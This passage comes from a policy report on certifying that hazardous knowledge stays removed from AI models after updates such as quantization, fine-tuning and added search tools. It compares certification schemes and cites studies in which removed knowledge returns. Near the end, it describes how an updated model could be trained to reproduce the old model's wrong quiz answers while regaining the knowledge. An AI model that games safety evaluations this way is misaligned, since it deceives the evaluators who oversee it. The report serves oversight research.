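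O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, far above chance. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. On the unfiltered questions, a model with no knowledge of the subject that always chose the longest answer would exceed the invented certificate's 30% limit.

### Merging, continued pretraining and repeated updates

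Most work on model merging treats it as a way to remove knowledge. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes a common method in which a developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change from the original. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry, merges models that have each had knowledge removed. For image generators, *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) handles successive removal requests by removing each concept from a separate copy and merging the copies.

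Merging a cleaned model with an ordinary one could plausibly bring the knowledge back, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. If removal moved a weight from 3 to 8, averaging the cleaned model with its original gives 5.5, which undoes half of the change. The effect on the model's answers need not be half, since many weights act together, so only a test would show whether the knowledge returns.

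The effect of continued pretraining on removed knowledge seems equally untested. The nearest evidence comes from the instruction training that brought back the news articles and from the fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, both far smaller than a real round of pretraining.

Researchers have studied repeated fine-tuning and repeated removal requests, but apparently nobody has followed one model through a year of mixed updates. A typical developer might fine-tune a model in March, merge it with another in June and quantize the result for release. Experiments on single updates cannot show whether the effects of successive updates would add up. But the tension between adapters and fine-tuning suggests that a model could pass testing after one update and fail after the next.

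### Search, tools and memory

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) gives an example of a search tool supplying knowledge that had been removed from a model. After researchers removed facts about Stephen King, the model completed the phrase "King of" with "Fantasy". With a search tool, it looked up the answer and wrote "Horror". After a second stage of training, it stopped searching and wrote the meaningless word "abilia". These are single cases, not an average over many questions.

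Measurements over many questions are less clear. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six combinations of model and removal method, with and without tools. It scored answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the correct ones:

| Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| On removed knowledge | 29.7 | 12.9 |
| On knowledge to keep | 34.9 | 17.3 |

The tools made the models worse at both useful tasks and recalling the removed knowledge, perhaps because these models used them badly. A more capable model might do better, so the low scores are not evidence that the removed knowledge was inaccessible. In the same study, memory, which stores information from earlier work outside the weights, preserved useful abilities but also restored access to the removed knowledge.

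The results are clearer when models are given the right document directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, even though they could not answer such questions without the passage. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the passage. No combination of these defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

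O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for the passage may not need the model's help. They also suggest that developers who keep their weights private might benefit, since they could give vetted researchers a version connected to a specialist database and offer everyone else the same model without it.

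## Could an impact analysis sort model updates into minor and major?

An impact analysis could probably identify updates that leave a model's weights unchanged, but it could not reliably sort the ones that change them. A software developer can work out which parts of an earlier evaluation a change affects, because software has separate parts with known connections. A neural network has no such parts, so a developer can't tell from an update's description whether knowledge removed from the model has come back. Testing every new set of weights may take less work than deciding which ones need it.

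### Existing proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed applying the Common Criteria or FIPS 140 rules on changed products to AI models. The categories assigned to updates below are therefore this report's own analysis, and no certifier has endorsed them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, such as fine-tuning a model, replacing it or giving it new tools. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while larger ones may require a new evaluation of the system. The paper counts changes to a system's core behaviour as larger ones, but someone still has to find out whether a particular round of fine-tuning has changed that behaviour.

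*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. Some changes to a tool require requalification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier qualification still holds, based on whether the change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives. The paper applies this idea to the documents that govern an AI system, not to model weights, so that the documents too would expire under stated conditions.

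Other papers leave the line between minor and major updates to whoever writes the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and give clear criteria for a material change. After such a change, the certificate would drop to a lower status until a review. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more lenient approach, in which the model stays in service while a representative sample of evaluations is run, depending on the significance of the change. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) argues that certification should guide how a model evolves as well as track its changes.

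European guidance on AI uses similarly general terms. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, organizations should treat major updates as significant system changes and reassess security. *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI by the law firm Kennedys, mentions lighter evaluations at trigger points in a model's life.

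*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes recertifying an aircraft system called Air Sight if its data distribution or model architecture changes by more than 30%. The resemblance to the 30% rule in FIPS 140-3 may be a coincidence. A limit like this would not protect a removal certificate, because a batch of training text in which 1% of the documents concern nerve agents hardly shifts the overall distribution. The paper's other triggers include a fall in accuracy below a set threshold, which evaluators can measure without knowing the cause.

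The US cloud programme FedRAMP already sorts AI changes. Its *Significant Change Notification* rules (2026) keep the three classes of its older process but normally require providers to give notice of changes that agencies used to approve. A provider that adds a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to new services, must notify its customers within 10 business days after finishing. A provider that adds an AI capability affecting federal data in a new way must announce its plans at least 30 business days before it starts. The provider classifies the change itself, and independent review is only recommended. Neither the old classes nor the new ones depend on what a model has learned.

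### Can anyone trace a change through a neural network?

An impact analysis depends on tracing what a change affects. In the router example, the manufacturer could do this by checking the commands that reach the firewall. But the weights that help a model answer a question about invoices may also help it answer one about nerve agents, and there is no interface between the two subjects to check.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far the effects of an update spread. In their main experiments they trained two language models, each time for one narrow purpose. They used adapters and usually 2,000 examples. One update taught medical questions, another legal questions, and a third taught the model to file science and technology news under business. They then compared the old and new versions' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions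 from eleven areas:

| Model and update | Answers changed on the intended subject | Answers changed on other subjects | Share of all changes that were on the intended subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
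| Llama 3.1 8B, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Processing the same questions in different batches changes 0.7% to 0.95% of an unaltered model's answers, so part of any difference is numerical noise. The medical update to Qwen changed 14 times as many answers on nonmedical subjects.

The developer's ordinary tests could miss this. After the medical update, 7.7% of Qwen's answers on other subjects switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

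A model can learn something from an update that its developer didn't intend, as happened with the news rule. The news questions always listed the categories in the same order, with business as option C and science and technology as option D. The models learned partly to prefer the letter C, and more than four-fifths of their changed answers on other subjects moved to that letter. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the share of changed answers on other subjects fell from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama. An impact analysis that accurately described this update as "a new rule for sorting news" would not have revealed the problem.

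Usama and Qadir also tested whether a description of an update predicts its effects. They had another model judge whether each question fell within the update's stated scope, and they measured each question's similarity to the training data. Neither method did much better than chance at identifying the unrelated questions whose answers would change. A short trial run of the same training did much better for most updates. A developer can therefore partly predict an update's effects, but only by training and measuring something. Even with such forecasts, a developer that wanted to keep unexpected changes to 5% of answers would have had to declare between 19% and 40% of all questions as possibly affected.

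Usama and Qadir's results undermine the argument a developer would most want to make, that an update about one subject leaves the evidence on another subject intact. The results do not show that a medical update restores knowledge of nerve agents, because Usama and Qadir did not study removed knowledge and also counted switches from one wrong answer to another.

A developer could try to build a model with separate parts. SGTM moves toward this by confining an unwanted subject to one region of the network. But further training on the subject undid the separation, presumably because the rest of the network can learn the subject too.

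### What could replace tracing

The closest equivalent to a list of altered source files is a complete record of the data used in an update. Evaluators could search it for the removed subject and related material. To stop the developer from altering the record afterwards, a certifier could require the developer to publish a hash of the data before training, much as Usama and Qadir require for an update's declared scope. Evaluators would find a batch of virology papers in the record, but it would not help with quantization, which uses no training text, or with general instruction data, which brought back removed news articles in one experiment.

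Repeating the removal tests measures the result directly, and evaluators can learn more from the repeat by comparing the two models question by question. Suppose the invented model from the first section gains 90 right answers after an update and loses 55. Its score rises from 26% to 29.5%, still under the 30% limit. Chance alone would produce a rise that large in the total score about once in 25 attempts, but it would produce a split as uneven as 90 to 55 among the changed answers only two or three times in 1,000. The evaluators would therefore have good reason to investigate the model even though it had formally passed.

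Counting every changed answer would be misleading here. Usama and Qadir found that after the medical and legal updates, answers changed 50% to 60% of the time when the old model had almost no preference between the options, and under 0.4% of the time when its preference was very strong. A model that is guessing about nerve agents should therefore change many of its answers after almost any update, even if it has learned nothing. Evaluators need to know whether the changes favour the right answers.

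The questions also have to be about the removed subject. If one user question in 10,000 is about nerve agents, an update that restored all the missing knowledge would change at most 0.01% of answers in ordinary use. That is far below the numerical noise, so monitoring everyday questions would not reveal the change.

Evaluators could also compare the models' activations, the numbers each layer calculates as a model reads a text. They would give the certified and updated models the same passages about the removed subject. A difference alone would mean little, because fine-tuning on invoices changes activations too. It would be more worrying if the updated model's activations had moved back towards those of the model before removal. To check that, the developer would have to keep a copy of the hazardous version and let evaluators use it. A model trained on filtered data has no such earlier version.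 There also seems to be no agreed threshold for how close the activations can get before it becomes a concern.

Comparing the probabilities that two models give to each answer is simpler. Usama and Qadir used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Across 256 trained variants, the average divergence on unrelated questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of changed answers, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A developer can calculate the divergence before any laboratory receives the model, so it might help decide which updates to examine first, although nobody seems to have checked whether it also correlates with the return of removed knowledge.

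### Why the share of changed weights misleads

A count of changed weights has little to do with an update's effect on removed knowledge, and the result depends on what one counts, although counting is easy and would be the obvious way to copy the 30% rule.

Adapters show the first problem. Many models contain matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16,777,216 numbers each. A rank-16 adapter, the kind that Usama and Qadir used, leaves such a matrix W in place and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

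W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the developer trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, which is 0.78% of the number of weights in W. But the product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W changes nearly every weight. The same update therefore counts as changing either 0.78% of the weights or almost all of them, depending on whether the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file.

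The count also doesn't reflect what the developer taught the model. An adapter trained on invoices and one trained on nerve agents can have the same number of parameters. Experiments with slight fine-tuning suggest that a change well within a 30% limit may restore knowledge that was removed from a model.

Quantization, at the other extreme, alters nearly every weight but moves each one by no more than half the distance between neighbouring permitted values. It would always exceed a 30% limit and need a full evaluation. That would have been justified for the models that recovered removed novels and news articles, but it would be wasted effort for models in which the removed content stays removed after rounding.

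Common Criteria warns that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on assurance. For software, this warning concerns exceptional cases, but for neural networks the number of changed weights seems almost useless for judging that effect.

A share can be informative if it measures something closer to the question. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of weights edited during removal that still differ from the original after rounding. Suppose the permitted values are 25 apart, as in the earlier 4-bit example, and removal moved each edited weight by 5. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, only 5 in 25, or 20%, will round to a different value, and the other 80% of the edits will disappear. With 8-bit values about 1.56 apart, all the edits would survive.

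The paper tested this on a model with about a billion parameters. Its removal method makes larger changes in a few selected layers, while other methods spread small changes throughout the model. A higher proportion of its edits survived 4-bit rounding. The measure covers only quantization, and an edit can survive rounding without keeping the removed knowledge out of the model.

### Matching updates to the existing categories

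The categories in both schemes assume a product made of documents and code, so a change to a model's weights could be classed as minor or major. Common Criteria typically treats a code change as minor if the evaluators never examined the code. Evaluators who have only questioned a model hold no documents about its individual weights, so a literal reading would make every change of weights minor. The European Commission's definition would make almost every change of weights major, because it classes a change as major if it may weaken the assurance.

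The table uses the category whose reasoning seems closest:

| Update | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Minor: maintenance after the developer's own tests | Non-security-relevant change: laboratory tests the affected requirements | A light check seems reasonable, but direct evidence is lacking |
| Quantization | Major, like a regenerated chip layout: re-evaluation | Vendor affirmation without tests, or an environment update with the full regression set | Testing is necessary, and affirmation is unsafe |
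| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Minor if the developer finds no affected evidence: maintenance | Non-security-relevant change, or a security-relevant update with the full regression set | The minor class is unsafe, since such training has sometimes restored knowledge |
| Fine-tuning on related text | Major: re-evaluation | Security-relevant update, or a full submission above 30% | The major class is right |
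| Merging with a model that has the knowledge | Major: re-evaluation | Full submission | Untested, but caution is sensible |
| Continued pretraining | Major: re-evaluation | Full submission | Hardly tested, but it can involve more text on the subject than was needed to undo filtering |
| New search function or tool | Major if the model receives a new kind of input: re-evaluation | No action outside the module boundary, otherwise a security-relevant update | The whole service needs testing, but the weights do not |
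| Second removal after the first has failed | Major under the EU rules: re-evaluation | Vulnerability fix: affected requirements and part of the regression set | New tests are necessary, because the second removal may not last either |

The rules are least reliable for quantization and unrelated fine-tuning, two of the most ordinary updates. In both cases the developer has a plausible reason to think nothing relevant has changed, because it is serving the same model in a smaller format or has trained the model on a different subject.

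*A Multi-Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance*, from the evaluation laboratory atsec, argues that Common Criteria should adopt graded categories like those of FIPS 140 so that developers can analyse changes more systematically. Finer grades would help with software, but they would not help a developer who cannot tell which grade an update belongs to.

### Five updates to the fictional model

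The following results are invented, like the model itself. The developer's certificate covers the 8-billion-parameter model together with its system prompt and tools. When the evaluators certified it, the model scored 26% on the quiz, where the limit is 30%, and 31% in the relearning test, where the limit is 35%. The developer then makes these updates:

| Update | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 | Quiz | Relearning test |
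|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typing error in the system prompt | Minor | Non-security-relevant change | 26% | 31% |
| 4-bit quantization | Major | Vendor affirmation possible | 41% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues | Minor | Non-security-relevant change or security-relevant update | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| New web search tool | Major | Possibly outside the module boundary | 71% with search | 32.5% |
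| Third small fine-tune, after two judged minor | Minor alone, possibly major in combination | Compared with the last validated version | 28% | 35.5% |

Both schemes would let the certificate cover the corrected prompt, though FIPS 140-3 would require a laboratory to check the change first. Somebody should at least read the edit, because correcting one letter can reverse an instruction, as it would if the developer had typed "now" instead of "not".

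The schemes differ most on quantization. A developer could describe it as recompiling the same model for smaller machines, which under FIPS 140-3 may need only the vendor's promise that the module still works. The European smart card guidance treats a regenerated layout as a new chip, which suggests that a promise would not be enough. The stricter approach is right here. The 4-bit version's score of 41% is equivalent to answering about 213 of the 1,000 questions reliably and guessing the rest, so the developer has to withdraw it.

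Ordinary regression tests might have missed the problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, quantization can weaken the removal of knowledge more than it weakens a model's general usefulness. But the outcome also depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the score for questions about the removed novels fell from 30.9 to 25.5 after 4-bit rounding. The same update can therefore be harmless for one certified model and disqualifying for another, just as the bootloader edit was minor for one smart card and major for another.

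*DurableUn* (2026) proposes dealing with quantization at the start, with a "durability certificate" showing that removal still holds after rounding. Its removal method met the certificate's requirements in all three training runs. The certificate resembles the FIPS 140 practice of listing the operational environments that a laboratory has tested. It matters most for models with published weights, because any user can quantize a downloaded model without the developer having an update to report. The paper notes that this takes a one-line command.

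The schemes divide differently over the customer-service fine-tune. The developer reads its 20,000 dialogues, finds nothing about chemistry and concludes that the change is minor. A Common Criteria authority that sees only the developer's report would probably agree. A FIPS 140 laboratory could accept the change as non-security-relevant or insist on the full regression set, depending on whether it believed customer-service training could affect the removed subject. Under the EU definition the change should be major, because nobody can rule out an effect. The European Commission similarly says that bug fixes may count as major because their effects are unpredictable. In this case the model passes both tests, which nobody could have known from the dialogues.

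Adding the web search tool changes neither the weights nor the relearning score. Under Common Criteria, it would probably count as a major change, because the model now receives web pages that it did not receive during the evaluation. Under FIPS 140-3, the classification depends on what the module boundary includes. If the certified module is the weights file, the search tool is outside it and the developer has nothing to revalidate, even though the service now answers 71% of the questions correctly.

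The last update adds a third small fine-tune, on legal letters. The first two, on customer-service dialogues and then on invoices, raised the relearning score from 31% to 32.5% and then to 34%. The third raises it to 35.5%, and the model fails. Each rise of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference between two such scores, about 2.1 points, so a reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would see nothing unusual. The total rise from the certified version is 4.5 points, about twice the standard error.

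Common Criteria covers this case in principle, because it recognizes that minor changes can add up to a major one. IPA's guidance in Japan also requires the developer to check the total change since certification. But if all three updates went through maintenance as minor, perhaps nobody ran a relearning test after any of them, and there would be no test results to add up. Under FIPS 140-3, a laboratory that ran the full tests each time would have found the failure at the third update.

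Usama and Qadir prove that the total drift outside the declared scopes of a series of updates is at most the sum of the drifts of the individual updates. This puts an upper limit on accumulated drift without retesting the whole history. If each of twelve updates changes at most 2% of all answers outside its declared scope, the total is at most 24%. The limit loosens with every update and, at 2% each, becomes useless after about 50, so comparing the latest version directly with the certified one is usually more informative.

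### Should any change of weights void the certificate?

A stricter rule would avoid the sorting by making each certificate apply to only one weights file. Anyone could check whether a certificate covers a model by comparing hashes. Developers could not get a risky update through by calling it minor, and certifiers would not have to judge descriptions that, on the evidence above, predict little. FIPS 140 already works this way, since a certificate does not cover a module changed without revalidation.

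The drawback is that an evaluation can take longer than the product lasts. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews about Common Criteria and an aviation software standard, reports that certification has minimal value in that case. One interviewee described software that developers rebuild every day or even every hour. A strict rule would also penalize a developer for improving its model. A developer that corrected a tendency to give bad medical advice, for example, would lose its certificate.

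The costs depend on what the developer must do to get the certificate back. Suppose that a full evaluation costs $150,000 and takes eight weeks. An impact analysis, including the authority's review, costs $5,000 and takes a week. A new round of removal tests costs $10,000 and takes three days. The developer changes the weights every month, and an authority would class three of the twelve updates as major. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter:

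| Rule | Work in a year | Cost | Wait for each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of weights needs a full evaluation | 12 full evaluations | $1,800,000 | 8 weeks |
| Minor and major tiers | 12 impact analyses and 3 full evaluations | $510,000 | 1 week for nine releases, 9 weeks for three |
| Any change of weights needs new removal tests | 12 rounds of tests and 1 full evaluation | $270,000 | 3 days |

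Under the first rule, certification would always lag behind the monthly releases, so customers would have to choose between a certified model and the current one. The tiers would save most of that money, but nine versions a year would be released with only the developer's opinion that the removed knowledge is still absent.

Under the third rule, as under the first, no certificate passes automatically to new weights. The third rule takes less work because the evaluators repeat only the tests of the result. They would still need the annual full evaluation to look for new attacks, write new questions and examine how the developer works.

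### When is sorting worth the trouble?

Sorting could still save money if evaluators used it to decide which updates to test. Let a be the cost of an impact analysis, t the cost of a round of tests, and p the share of updates that the analysis sends for testing. Sorting then costs a + p × t per update, while testing everything costs t. Sorting is cheaper only if

a < (1 − p) × t

With the invented figures and a quarter of updates sent for testing, sorting costs an average of $7,500 per update, including the tests, compared with $10,000 for testing every update. The developer saves $30,000 a year across its twelve releases, but few certifiers would think that justifies leaving nine of them untested.

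Computing power for the quiz is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a model of this size can answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions quickly. Usama and Qadir show that if an update changes none of the answers to 451 questions, evaluators can certify with 95% confidence that it changes at most 2% of answers overall. In that case, 172 questions are enough with a test designed for a limit fixed in advance. The evaluators need a method that allows for repeated checking. In a simulation, recalculating an ordinary confidence limit after every five questions wrongly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at the maximum allowed change, instead of the intended 5%.

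Monthly testing also limits how long a mistake lasts. The updated model in the earlier example had an 8% chance of passing by luck. It would pass twice in a row less than 1% of the time if the evaluators used fresh questions each month. With the same questions every month, it would probably give much the same answers, so a second pass would add little evidence.

A single overall score can hide the fact that a model has regained all its knowledge of one topic. If the quiz covers 25 topics with 40 questions each, and an update fully restores one topic, the model gains about 30 right answers and scores 29%, which is still a pass. Usama and Qadir found the same weakness in their certificates, where a low average can hide that an update has rewritten the answers to one kind of question. Evaluators would need separate limits for the most dangerous topics, and more questions on each.

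Written answers are harder to compare automatically than multiple-choice ones. When Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model twice with different batching, 11% to 21% of its replies in open-ended chat changed in substance. An automatic comparison of written answers would therefore raise many false alarms. Human experts or another model would have to grade the replies for hazardous content, which takes longer and costs more.

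Developers might also train their models to pass. Usama and Qadir greatly reduced unintended changes by training the updated model to reproduce the old model's answers on a sample of questions. If a developer did this with questions on the removed subject, the model could learn to repeat the certified version's wrong guesses while the knowledge returned to its weights, and the quiz score would stay at 26%. The relearning test might expose the problem, which is a reason to keep it in the monthly round even though it takes more work.

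The relearning test's cost also grows the most with model size, because the evaluators have to train a copy of the model. If a round of tests for a very large model cost $200,000, sorting would save about $145,000 per update, or $1.74 million a year. The incentive to rely on an impact analysis would then be strongest for the largest models, which probably have the most hazardous knowledge to recover.
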